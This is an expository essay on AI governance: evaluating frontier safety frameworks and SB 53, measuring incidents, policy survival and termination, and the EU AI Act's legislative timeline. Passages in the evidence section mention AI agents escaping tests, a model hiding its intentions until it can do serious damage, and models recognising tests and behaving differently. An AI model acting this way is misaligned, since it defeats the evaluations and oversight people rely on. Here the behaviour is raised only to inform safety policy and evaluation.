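Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, asked what companies had promised in the first place. They compared 12 companies' safety frameworks with 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. (OpenAI's 83.3% on the White House commitments comes from a much easier test, so it would be a mistake to compare the two.)

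An AI company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion in the study would score 54%, three times the median. This is probably the study's most useful figure for a regulator who wants to raise standards. A company could fairly object that its industry is too young to meet the standards of nuclear power, but it would have a harder time objecting to commitments that competitors have already made.

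Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company could do well with an excellent framework that it ignores, or badly with careful engineers and a short framework. The study is more informative about whether anyone could later check a company's behaviour against its promises. Many frameworks use the kind of vague language that makes SB 53 hard to enforce, such as saying that a company "may consider" pausing development. All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Companies typically addressed loss of control by describing research they hoped to do.

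Some commitments had also weakened from one version to the next without a clear explanation. If evaluators of SB 53 check only whether a company follows its current framework, compliance could improve even as the commitments weaken. Evaluators should also compare old and new versions.

### Evidence that can stand in for outcomes

Since evaluators can't wait for disasters, they need something that happens more often and is related to them. An obvious candidate is the number of AI incidents in public databases, but three things affect that number at once:

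reported incidents = amount of use × risk per use × share of incidents reported

Suppose a law halves the risk of an incident per hour of AI agent work. Meanwhile, companies triple their use of agents, and a new reporting requirement doubles the share of incidents that are reported. Reported incidents will triple, so the law will look like a failure.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a public database tracks real events. The test case was self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. The AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on press reports, recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded zero to 22 collisions.

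The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The researchers also used each series to sort months into phases, such as a rapid increase in incidents, and the phases matched 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. An evaluator with only the press-based data would therefore have learned very little about when collisions were rising or falling.

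California also makes these companies report how many miles their cars drive autonomously. Using that figure, Abraham and colleagues found that incidents per million miles seemed to fall while the number of incidents stayed roughly flat, although the fall was small enough to be chance. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent might be the number of hours they run, including inside the company. Without such a measure, California's annual summaries of incident reports under SB 53 won't show whether agents are getting safer.

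The same researchers also tried to measure the effect of particular policies on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. They found a large fall in risk after TikTok introduced a rule in August 2020, and no improvement after the EU's AI Act. The database contained hardly any deepfake incidents before 2023, so I wouldn't put much weight on the 2020 fall, though it makes sense that a platform can remove videos more quickly than a law can change the behaviour of anonymous users.

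Near misses, such as an agent escaping from a test without hurting anyone, are a more promising measure for loss of control. If they fell from 40 a year to 20, an evaluator would have decent evidence after a single year, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time (assuming the events are independent). She would still have to check that developers hadn't stopped reporting them. She would also be assuming that small failures and disasters have similar causes. A rule that stops careless agents from escaping from a test might do nothing about a model that hides its intentions until it can do serious damage.

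Independent audits can show whether a company does what it says, such as having someone read the alerts from its monitoring system, but they can't show that the system would catch a failure nobody has thought of. New York's experience suggests that a requirement to hire an auditor is worth little if the rules allow an audit based on invented data.

Evaluators come closest to answering the question about causes when they test safeguards, because they can use a proper comparison group. An evaluator could give a model 1,000 chances to break out of a sealed test with a new safeguard switched on, and another 1,000 with it switched off. If the model escapes three times with the safeguard and 30 times without it, the safeguard almost certainly made the difference in that test. The result may not hold for the next model, or for one that recognises the test and behaves differently. It also doesn't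 show whether the company would have built the safeguard without the law. Still, if a law requires a safeguard, this kind of test is probably the best available evidence that the requirement is useful.

### Who may not want to know

An evaluation can damage careers and budgets. Perry and Uuk warn that officials who expect bad news may hinder an evaluation or attack it afterwards, for example by calling the data inadequate or the findings inconclusive. These complaints are sometimes true, which makes them hard for outsiders to judge.

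In response to the Comptroller's audit, the New York department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another, including better training and clearer instructions for people who want to complain. But it denied that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance, and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited.

The department also declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations that didn't depend on complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. It may be short of staff, but it can't reasonably treat a lack of complaints as reassuring when most of the test calls went to the wrong place.

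Companies have similar reasons to avoid finding out. A developer that keeps careful records of near misses creates evidence for lawsuits against it. A law could reduce this fear by stopping courts from using near-miss reports against the company that files them. But people harmed by a later accident might then lose evidence that the company knew about the danger. Limiting the protection to incidents that hurt nobody, and to companies that then fix the fault, seems a fair compromise.

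Evaluators have interests too. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells Local Law 144 audits and would benefit if employers expected tougher enforcement. Their account of the Comptroller's findings largely agrees with DLA Piper's, but DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers and has much the same incentive.

Even an honest evaluation can't settle whether a law succeeded if nobody agreed on what it was for. If Local Law 144 was meant to create public information about hiring tools, 116 audits are a modest success, but if it was meant to reduce discrimination, there is no result to report. SB 53 will probably face the same problem. Its supporters can point to published frameworks, since the legislature wanted transparency, and its critics can point to a breach that fell outside the reporting duty. Opponents of AI regulation can add that the companies paid for nothing,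 since there was no catastrophe before or after the law. A few years without a catastrophe are too little evidence to support either side.

### Preparing the evaluation before the law starts

Many of these problems are easy to prevent while a bill is still a draft and very hard to fix later. Drafters should first write down a goal that someone could fail to meet. "Improve the safety of advanced AI" is too vague. For the invented reporting law, a better goal would be that the agency warns other developers within seven days whenever a report describes a fault they might share. An auditor could check this after a year. Meeting this goal wouldn't necessarily prevent disasters, so drafters should also explain in the law why they expect faster warnings to help. If the warnings go out on time and developers keep running into the same faults, evaluators will know which part of the reasoning was wrong.

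The law also has to ensure that the right data is collected. An agency should collect figures on incidents and agent use before the new duties begin, because nobody can reconstruct them reliably afterwards. The law could also require companies that consider themselves exempt to file a one-page statement explaining why. In New York, a rule like this would have let researchers tell exempt employers from those ignoring the law.

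Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. They recommend that companies submit every audit to the agency in a standard machine-readable format, and that old versions stay public. Both would also be easy to require for safety frameworks and transparency reports.

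Some data on frontier developers will have to stay confidential. The law can still give an independent body, such as a state auditor, the right to see complete incident reports and publish its conclusions. That body shouldn't be the agency that enforces the law, because the agency would be evaluating its own work. Like the regulator, the independent body will need some technical staff.

Finally, the evaluation needs a deadline and someone to carry it out. After six months there would be little to evaluate except outputs, and after ten years the models covered would no longer be in use. Two years is a reasonable compromise for a reporting duty, with an earlier review if a serious incident falls outside the law.

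One review may not be enough, so a law should also set a date for a follow-up. In a separate 2023 audit, the Comptroller made recommendations on how New York City's own agencies use AI. When his office checked back, it found that by April 2026 the city had only partially carried them out and still relied on agencies to report which AI tools they used (City & State, 2026).

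## Maintaining, replacing or ending the policy

A policy that does well in an evaluation can still end. Between 1989 and 2012, British executive agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than agencies that met them. Ministers tended to close agencies that an earlier minister had created. Whether a law on advanced AI survives may depend as much on who holds office, and who would lose out if it were repealed, as on its results.

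It is often hard to tell whether a government has maintained a policy, replaced it (succession) or ended it (termination). An agency can close while its work moves to another office, and a law can stay on the books after it has stopped mattering. Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* describes three ways for new officeholders to undo a law: repeal it, cut off its funding, or pass another that makes it irrelevant. If the agency in the invented reporting law lost all five of its engineers, the policy would still formally count as maintained because developers would keep filing reports, even though nobody there would understand them.

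### What keeps a policy alive

A president acting alone can revoke an executive order but can't repeal a law, so a policy's legal form affects how easily it can be ended. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that US agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, found a similar pattern among 63 federal bodies from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. The 25 created by law lasted 36.9 years on average, while the eight created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years. Legal form may not explain the whole gap, since eight of the 63 were emergency relief bodies that nobody expected to last, and some of these may be among the eight created by order.

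An agency established by law still can't operate without funding. In 1995, a new Republican majority in Congress refused to fund the Bureau of Mines, and within three months it had closed and more than 1,200 people had lost their jobs. Programmes that depend on annual spending decisions face this risk every year, and an institute that tests AI models would normally be one of them. The researcher Stuart Kasdin said on the Niskanen Center's podcast that entitlements and tax breaks tend to survive better.

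Someone also has to defend the policy. On the same podcast, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that organised groups matter more to a policy's survival than its poll numbers on the day it passes. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, has millions of beneficiaries who would notice a cut. But when Congress expanded Medicare in 1988, it charged older people new premiums at once for benefits they would receive later. Their protests led to the expansion's repeal 16 months after it passed, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government.

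Laws on frontier developers lack Medicare's advantage, because a few companies bear the cost and the many people who benefit can't tell when a law has prevented a disaster. Patashnik considers this combination a warning sign. A law's drafters can create some defenders, such as auditors who earn their living from mandatory audits, or companies that already comply and don't want rivals to undercut them. But auditors would defend a useless audit just as hard as a useful one.

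Finally, people adapt their habits and equipment to a policy. Suppose a developer expects to spend $2 million to build an incident-reporting system and $200,000 a year to run it. Before the developer builds the system, repeal would save it both costs. Afterwards, repeal would save only the $200,000 a year, which would hardly justify a lobbying campaign.

The political scientist Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that lasting reforms also break up the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups. Airline deregulation is one of his cases. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes, closed in 1985, so airlines that disliked competition no longer had an agency to complain to.

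All of this takes time, so policies are most vulnerable when they are young. Patashnik cites a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, which found that a federal programme has a 4% to 5% chance each year of changing or ending during its first decade, or between one in three and two in five over the ten years. The chance of termination alone is only about 1% a year. He also cites evidence that Congress is more likely to repeal laws passed by one party. The Frontier Act needs Republican votes in the Senate, and winning them should help it last longer.

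### How often government bodies end

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested the common belief that government agencies live for ever. He compared the US agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973 and found that most of the earlier agencies had survived. Lewis later studied agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that most had ended by 1997.

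| Study | Bodies counted | Share that ended | Approximate rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | US agencies that existed in 1923, checked in 1973 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies created from 1946 to 1997 | 59% | 3.8% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies, followed until 2007 | 75% | 2.5% |

(Lewis's article gives his result as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The yearly rates divide the number of endings by the years the bodies existed.)

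Much of the difference comes from Kaufman's sample. It missed any agency created and closed between his two lists, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1950. This matters because just over half of the New Deal's 63 bodies lasted no more than 12 years. The agencies on his 1923 list had also already survived any earlier dangers. Kaufman admitted that his selection favoured continuity. It also covered only agencies inside the executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones.

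The two studies also measure slightly different things. Lewis counts an agency as ended if it closed completely or if its name, location and functions all changed, even if some staff and duties continued. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. Kaufman noticed the same thing on a smaller scale and concluded that government activities tend to outlast the agencies responsible for them. So it is reasonable to believe that agencies end fairly often but governments seldom give up an activity.

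Researchers still disagree about what counts as the end of an organisation. Those interested in political control may count even a change of name, because a politician chose to make it, while those interested in how institutions adapt count an ending only when nothing of the organisation is left (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017, *Organizational Demography*). Across the studies that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed, an average of 54% of organisations ended, or about 1.5% a year.

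Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of being ended is about 67% higher when the president is from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. The risk is also about twice as high when one party controls both the presidency and Congress. Both conditions applied to President Biden's AI policies in January 2025, when Republicans took control of the presidency and Congress.

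New officeholders don't always act at once. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians hesitate to close an agency because closure is costly and hard to reverse. They wait to see how the agency performs, so its risk of being closed can rise for several years before it falls. This reasoning applies less to a policy that hasn't been implemented, since ending it costs little.

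### Six AI policies that ended or changed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. President Trump, who had campaigned against the order as a burden on innovation, revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The reporting requirement ended with the order because the Commerce Department had proposed but never finalized a regulation to make reporting routine.

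The parts of Biden's order that lasted longer were mostly finished, useful to the new administration, or written into state law. Agencies had already published technical guidance, and the Trump administration's rules for federal agencies, issued that April, kept the chief AI officers that the order had required. California also used the order's figure of 10^26 in SB 53.

The US AI Safety Institute, set up within NIST soon after the order, survived in altered form. Congress had considered bills to establish it in law but hadn't passed one. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told it to focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign models, and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. CAISI stayed in NIST and kept its role of testing models under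 voluntary agreements with developers. The new administration disliked the earlier emphasis on safety, but it still needed people who could test models, and companies had reason to want a single office to deal with.

Whether the institute "ended" depends on the definition. Under Lewis's definition, it didn't, because it stayed in the same place. A researcher interested in political control would count the new name and mission as the end of one body and the start of another. For AI safety, the practical question is which tests the staff stopped doing, since a new mission could end work on loss of control without changing the budget.

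The "diffusion" rule had less support. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, to control where companies could send advanced AI chips. Close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced limits, and existing restrictions on rivals such as China continued. Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May, but two days earlier the new administration announced that it was withdrawing it.

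The older controls on China stayed, though the administration later relaxed some of them. Nvidia and several governments had opposed the diffusion rule, and no company had yet reorganised its sales around it. Critics also argued that limits on friendly countries would push those countries towards Chinese chips, and if that was right, withdrawing the rule corrected a mistake.

Colorado's AI Act was a statute, so ending it took more work. Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement* says that even Governor Polis raised concerns soon after the law passed in 2024. The legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026 with one that starts on 1 January 2027. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the requirements that the new law dropped, including the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic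 discrimination and the annual impact assessments.

The new law still requires companies to tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain it within 30 days, and they can ask the company to correct false data and have a person review the decision. The new law is broader than the old one in one respect, because it drops the exemption for small businesses, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Fines can reach $20,000 per violation.

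Replacing the law also hurt some companies that had prepared early. The 2024 law offered a legal defence to companies that followed a recognised risk framework and found and fixed their own violations, but its replacement doesn't. Companies' habits protect a policy only if enough companies form them before opponents get another chance to change it, and the delay gave opponents that chance.

The replacement isn't secure either. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement was on hold after xAI's lawsuit against the earlier law. A court ordered the pause at both sides' request, so compliance is due on 1 January but enforcement may not begin then. In late October, business groups asked the attorney general to revisit the detailed rules, partly because they had so little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For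 Longer Compliance Window*.

The EU made a smaller change. Its Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to start.

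The lack of technical standards was a good reason to delay the high-risk rules. The Omnibus kept the duties for general-purpose models, and the AI Office gained its powers to enforce them on schedule. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that create non-consensual sexual images. Its effect on the high-risk rules will depend on whether standards bodies use the extra time to finish their work. If they don't, companies will be able to make the same argument for another delay in 2027.

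A company can change its own policy faster than a legislature can change a law. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic kept the rest of the policy in place and added commitments to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

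The argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may give less careful rivals the lead. That argument is serious, but a pledge that applies only when a company is well ahead won't slow a close race, when a pause might matter most. No regulator could have vetoed the change. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks, but it doesn't stop them from weakening those frameworks. A commitment to pause that several developers made to each other, or to the government, would be harder for one of them to drop.

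These six cases can't show how often AI policies fail, because they were selected for having ended or changed. The sample has too few survivors, the opposite of the problem with Kaufman's. The cases do fit Lewis's finding about legal form. One president or department could end the executive order and the diffusion rule, while Colorado and the EU had to negotiate with legislators and kept more of their original policies.

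### How hard should a policy be to change?

Making a policy hard to remove is useful only if the policy is good. The US government created the Federal Helium Reserve in the 1920s to supply its airships, and Congress didn't vote to end it until the mid-1990s. A rule for advanced AI could become obsolete much sooner. If small models become as dangerous as today's large ones, a law based on training compute may keep engineers and officials busy without reducing the risk. Ending the law would then be a success, especially if the staff could move to more useful work.

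Sunset clauses can force a decision by ending a law or agency on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The Cato Institute's *Sunsetting to Reform and Abolish Federal Agencies* goes further by proposing a federal commission to examine whether agencies and programmes are needed at all. Cato, a libertarian think tank, wants smaller government, but its argument can appeal to people who don't, because officials rarely volunteer to close their own programme and legislators have little reason to review one that causes no trouble.

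Renewal has to get past the same veto points as a new bill. If any bill has a 17% chance of getting through Congress, as in the earlier example of eight hurdles, a law with a sunset clause has a 17% chance of surviving its expiry date. If the law instead continues by default and opponents need a bill to repeal it, it has an 83% chance of surviving. This example exaggerates the difference, because Congress can attach a renewal to a budget or defence bill, but whether a law expires or continues by default can matter more than its quality.

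Bodies with sunset clauses don't always end on time. The 11 New Deal bodies with such clauses lasted 21.6 years on average, compared with 29.8 for the rest. But Kuipers and colleagues find that bodies with a sunset clause are more likely to end than those without one.

Patashnik advises supporters to make a programme expire soon if it will quickly win a strong constituency, because the beneficiaries will demand renewal. If the benefits are widely spread, he recommends making the programme as permanent as possible, or at least making it last ten years. Laws on catastrophic AI risk have widely spread benefits. His advice is sound for keeping such laws in force, but ten years is a long time to keep a technical rule about AI that might be wrong.

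A sensible compromise is to make some parts of a law permanent and review others regularly. The agency, its power to demand information and the duty to report incidents could be permanent, because a government will probably need them however AI models change. The agency could be required to review the compute threshold every two years and explain its decision to keep, change or drop it. If the agency missed the deadline, the old threshold would stay in force, so the law couldn't lapse through neglect alone.

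Sunset clauses are better suited to severe emergency powers. A mistaken order to suspend a company's AI development could cost billions of dollars, so an order might expire after 90 days unless officials produced new evidence. The deadline would protect companies from a suspension that continued only because nobody wanted to be responsible for lifting it. If the danger remained, officials could renew the order without returning to the legislature.

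### The work of keeping a policy alive

Most maintenance is routine. Someone has to read the agency's draft budget, comment on new regulations, follow lawsuits and notice when a department leaves a senior post empty. They also have to brief legislators who have joined since the law passed, and keep records of what the policy has achieved. When part of the law stops working, they need a replacement ready before opponents use the fault as a reason to repeal the whole law.

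Businesses already pay people to do much of this work. In Colorado, trade groups had a reason to keep working after the replacement law passed, because details such as what counts as meaningful human review were still undecided. Law firms such as Jones Walker explain each change to companies that may hire them. A person who loses a job because of a faulty algorithm usually can't pay anyone to follow a rulemaking for two years. Neither can the people who would be harmed by a future AI disaster, because they don't know they would be among the victims.

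Donors and foundations could fund maintenance, but it produces few achievements to put in an annual report. Helping to pass a law is easier to present as a success than helping an agency keep its budget, especially when the budget might have survived anyway. Researchers have neglected maintenance too. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that analysts usually ask whether a policy can pass but rarely whether it will build enough support to last.

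Some laws don't need their own full-time advocate, because one person could follow several similar state laws if they had enough time to act when something changed. The most predictable danger is a change of government, so advocates can prepare by finding supporters in both parties and getting the most important duties into law. They should also decide beforehand which parts they would give up. In Colorado, a consumer group might have accepted losing annual impact assessments if the legislature had kept the duty of reasonable care.

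## Whether policy follows the stages in order, and how long it takes

Colorado replaced its AI law before any company had to comply with it, so the policy went from adoption to succession without implementation or evaluation. Cases like this are common, and some political scientists think they are a good reason to give up the stage model. Advocates who expect the stages to come in order may stop working on a bill's contents too early and wait too long to prepare for its enforcement.

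### The case against the stages

Paul Sabatier wanted to replace the stage model with his own coalition framework. In *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process* (1991), he wrote that the model had "outlived its usefulness", mainly because it isn't a causal theory. If a bill sits in committee for three years, an analyst can use the model to name the stage where it is stuck, but not to explain why it is stuck or what would get it moving.

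Sabatier and his colleague Hank Jenkins-Smith also complained that the model makes hardly any predictions that could turn out to be wrong. It allows a policy to stall at any stage, go back or skip ahead, so almost any history fits it. Sabatier's own framework is easier to test because it predicts that people give up secondary beliefs more readily than policy core beliefs.

*From Policy Implementation to Policy Change* (Sabatier, 2005) gives examples of events the model misdescribes. Evaluations of old programmes put new problems on the agenda, and officials carrying out a vague law end up finishing its formulation. Sabatier also thought the model had a top-down bias, because it follows one major law from its authors downwards. Most policy areas contain many laws and proposals at several levels of government, none of them dominant. American AI policy in 2026 fits this description well. California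 was enforcing one law, New York was preparing for another and Congress was redrafting a bill that might override both, so no single stage described AI policy as a whole.

Few scholars now claim that the policy cycle describes how policy is made. Paul Cairney writes in his Public Policy Design post that most scholars use it "to describe what does not happen". They teach students the tidy version, explain why it is inaccurate and then introduce something better. Weible and colleagues, who include Cairney, admit that the cycle has become a strawman. If so, another example of a policy that went through the stages out of order only refutes a claim that few scholars make. The complaint about causes is harder to answer.

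### Two ways to defend them

The stages can be defended as a list of jobs that every government performs in some order, which is how Lasswell's functions began. On this reading, Colorado doesn't contradict the model, because evaluation doesn't have to come before succession. But this defence gives up much of the model's usefulness, because an advocate can't use a list of jobs to predict what is likely to happen next. Weible and colleagues concede that the functions come with no theory of how they relate to each other.

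In *Reconciling Streams and Cycles* (2013), Howlett, McConnell and Perl keep the sequence of stages but accept that governments compress, skip or reorder them, and that people may formulate a solution before the problem reaches the agenda. They keep the stages because the alternatives cover less of the policy process. Kingdon's three streams explain how an issue reaches the agenda, but he didn't use them to explain how officials implement a law. Sabatier's coalitions explain who is fighting and why, but not much about how a government decides.

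*Moving Policy Theory Forward* (2016) adds two streams, process and programme, to Kingdon's problem, policy and politics streams. The process stream is the official deliberation that begins once an issue is on the agenda. The programme stream consists of the people who work out the details of policy instruments and run them. Different streams meet at each stage.

| Stage | What changes |
|---|---|
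| Agenda-setting | Problem, policy and politics meet, and the process stream begins |
| Formulation | Politics separates while specialists match solutions to the problem |
| Decision | Politics returns |
| Implementation | The policy stream separates and the programme stream joins |
| Evaluation | The policy stream rejoins |

This is an improvement because it at least offers a reason why a policy moves to the next stage, which is that new people arrive with new aims. Howlett and colleagues also place Sabatier's coalitions inside the streams, so each stage has people fighting over it. But the result has so many parts that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Their most testable claim is that the politics stream separates during formulation in many jurisdictions.

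### The EU AI Act as a test

Most EU laws start as a proposal from the Commission. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each adopt a position on it. They then negotiate a joint text in meetings called trilogues, with the Commission's help, and both vote on the result.

The early stages of the AI Act came in roughly the order the textbooks describe. The European Commission dates the Council's strong interest in AI to a summit in September 2017. The Commission published a strategy in April 2018 and appointed an expert group, which first met that June. In April 2019, it endorsed the group's seven ethical principles. Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* reports that the Commission gave itself a year to see whether companies would follow them without a law. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. *Taxonomy to Regulation*,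 a 2024 paper on the Act, analyses the legislative process using the first three stages of the cycle.

The proposal regulated AI by its use. For example, software that screens job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would not. A model that can do both jobs doesn't fit this scheme. According to *A law for foundation models*, the approach looked reasonable when the Commission prepared it around 2019 and 2020, because such models were still niche.

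ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, 19 months after the proposal. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that its popularity surprised EU legislators. Risto Uuk, who wrote the 2019 policymaking paper with Perry, disputes the usual story that ChatGPT caught them unprepared. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026), he recalls that the Future of Life Institute (his employer) and others had warned about general-purpose AI in August 2021.

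Uuk helped to shape these rules, so he has a reason to say that the institutions learned from people like him. But the dates support him. Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, added an article on general-purpose AI in late 2021. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) presents this as a smaller step than Uuk does, since the new article mostly said that the Act didn't cover such AI unless someone used it for a regulated purpose. France, the next chair, proposed real duties, which member states discussed on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, only six days after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can hardly have shaped the text.

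Its influence is much clearer in Parliament. In April 2023, Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position* reported that new AI systems had prompted the members leading the work to take up general-purpose AI, and that some members wanted a separate law. Parliament instead put tiered rules for foundation models into its position of 14 June 2023. That autumn, governments including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged Parliament's approach. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reports that Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called foundation models the "most difficult" issue. The two sides reached a deal in December, after a 36-hour session.

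So agenda-setting and formulation reopened during legitimation. Kingdon's account explains this better than the stage model does, because specialists had already identified a problem and drafted some rules when a sudden event gave politicians a reason to care. The claim that politics is absent during formulation fits this case poorly, since ministers and members of Parliament were writing the new rules themselves while they bargained over them.

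The EU AI Act's history also supports Sabatier's complaint about a single cycle. IAPP reports that negotiators were trying to learn from criticism of how the EU enforces its data protection law, so the evaluation of one law was affecting the formulation of another. The later stages overlapped too. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) dates the creation of the AI Office to 24 January 2024, seven weeks before Parliament's final vote. Formulation continued after the Act became law, when nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting the Code of Practice.

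The formal steps did happen in order, because EU procedure requires it. The stage model is therefore a decent guide to the official calendar, but it doesn't show well when people can still change a law's contents. An organisation that had stopped trying to influence the contents in April 2021, thinking that formulation was over, would have missed the whole argument about general-purpose models.

### Nine years in doublings

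The table divides the Act's history into periods, mostly using dates from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The last column shows how many times METR's time horizon would double in each period at the current rate of about once every four months.

| Period | Main work | Nearest stage | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2017 – Apr 2019 | Strategy and ethical principles | Research and agenda-setting | 19 | 4.8 |
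| Apr 2019 – Apr 2021 | Deciding to regulate and drafting the proposal | Formulation | 24 | 6.0 |
| Apr 2021 – June 2023 | Council and Parliament settle their positions | Legitimation, with formulation reopened | 26 | 6.5 |
| June – Dec 2023 | Trilogues | Legitimation, with formulation still open | 6 | 1.5 |
| Dec 2023 – May 2024 | Legal checks and final votes | Legitimation | 5 | 1.3 |
| May 2024 – Aug 2025 | Preparing for the duties on general-purpose models | Implementation | 14 | 3.5 |
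| Aug 2025 – Aug 2026 | Duties apply, but the Commission can't enforce them | Implementation | 12 | 3.0 |

The Act took 37 months from proposal to adoption. The growth in the time horizon over that period would be:

growth = 2^(months ÷ 4) = 2^(37 ÷ 4) ≈ 600

If a model could do one-hour tasks when the Commission made its proposal, its successors could do 600-hour tasks by the final vote, or about 15 weeks of full-time work. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they could do tasks of about 39 hours. Legislators following the same procedure therefore fall much further behind than they did when the Commission began.

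Nobody knows whether this trend will continue for another three years, and METR can't yet measure horizons of hundreds of hours. A law also doesn't become obsolete every time the horizon doubles. A duty to report serious incidents could still work after ten doublings with small changes, while a list of approved tests might be out of date before the second.

The table is more useful for showing where the time went. All the trilogues together, including the widely publicized 36-hour session, took only six months. The two institutions spent more than four times as long settling their own positions, and another 26 months passed between adoption and enforcement. Even a country that passed its law in a month could still take two years to start enforcing it.

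The EU can move faster. The Council took three and a half months to go from agreeing its position on the Omnibus, the package that postponed some of the Act's duties, on 13 March 2026 to giving final approval on 29 June. The same two steps took over 17 months for the original Act. But the Omnibus only amended an existing law, and many of the duties it would postpone were due to start on 2 August. A deadline like that probably speeds up lawmaking more than an appeal to hurry does.

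Evaluation is hardest to fit into this calendar. Sabatier recommended judging programmes over a decade or more because early verdicts were often unfair. For example, France's university institutes of technology looked like a failure until their supporters had spent ten years learning what attracted students. The first review of an AI law can't wait that long. At the current rate, ten years would contain 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase, though that is too far ahead to extrapolate the trend.

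### Working on several stages at once

Governments can save time by starting later stages before earlier ones finish. Suppose the invented reporting law spends 12 months in parliament, and the agency then needs nine months to hire staff and six to write guidance. If these steps happen one after another, the law is ready to work after 27 months. If the agency hires and drafts while parliament debates, then needs three months after the vote to adjust to the final text, the law is ready after 15 months, which saves a year, or three doublings.

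The drawback of preparing early is that the bill may fail. If the preparation costs $1 million and the bill has a 60% chance of passing, the expected waste is $400,000, which seems a fair price for getting an incident office a year earlier. Early spending would be harder to justify on something expensive and hard to reuse, such as a national licensing system. Legislators may also object if officials act as though the vote has already happened. The easiest work to justify is work that would be useful under any version of the law, such as hiring people who understand the models.

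Advocates can keep drafts ready in the same way. Parliament could write its rules within months of ChatGPT's release partly because the Council had been arguing about general-purpose AI for over a year. But drafts need updating. Parliament's 2023 text, for example, defined "foundation models", but the final Act dropped the term and referred only to general-purpose AI. It also helps to write an idea both as a short amendment, which can be added to a bill already under discussion, and as a complete bill, for when there isn't one.

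Legislators can also settle the main duties and leave the details to a body that can revise them. When time was running short in 2023, Brando Benifei, Parliament's other lead negotiator, suggested that the future AI Office could work out some of the specifics. The Code of Practice came from a similar approach. Uuk values it as a way to update expectations without reopening the law.

Delegation isn't necessarily quick, though. The code appeared almost a year after the Act entered into force and 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply. Delegation also moves important choices away from elected politicians. Gstrein and colleagues think the Act as a whole leaves questions about democratic legitimacy unresolved. A months-long drafting process favours organisations that can pay someone to attend, so the law should at least require the body in charge to publish its reasons and let legislators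 overrule it.

### What haste costs

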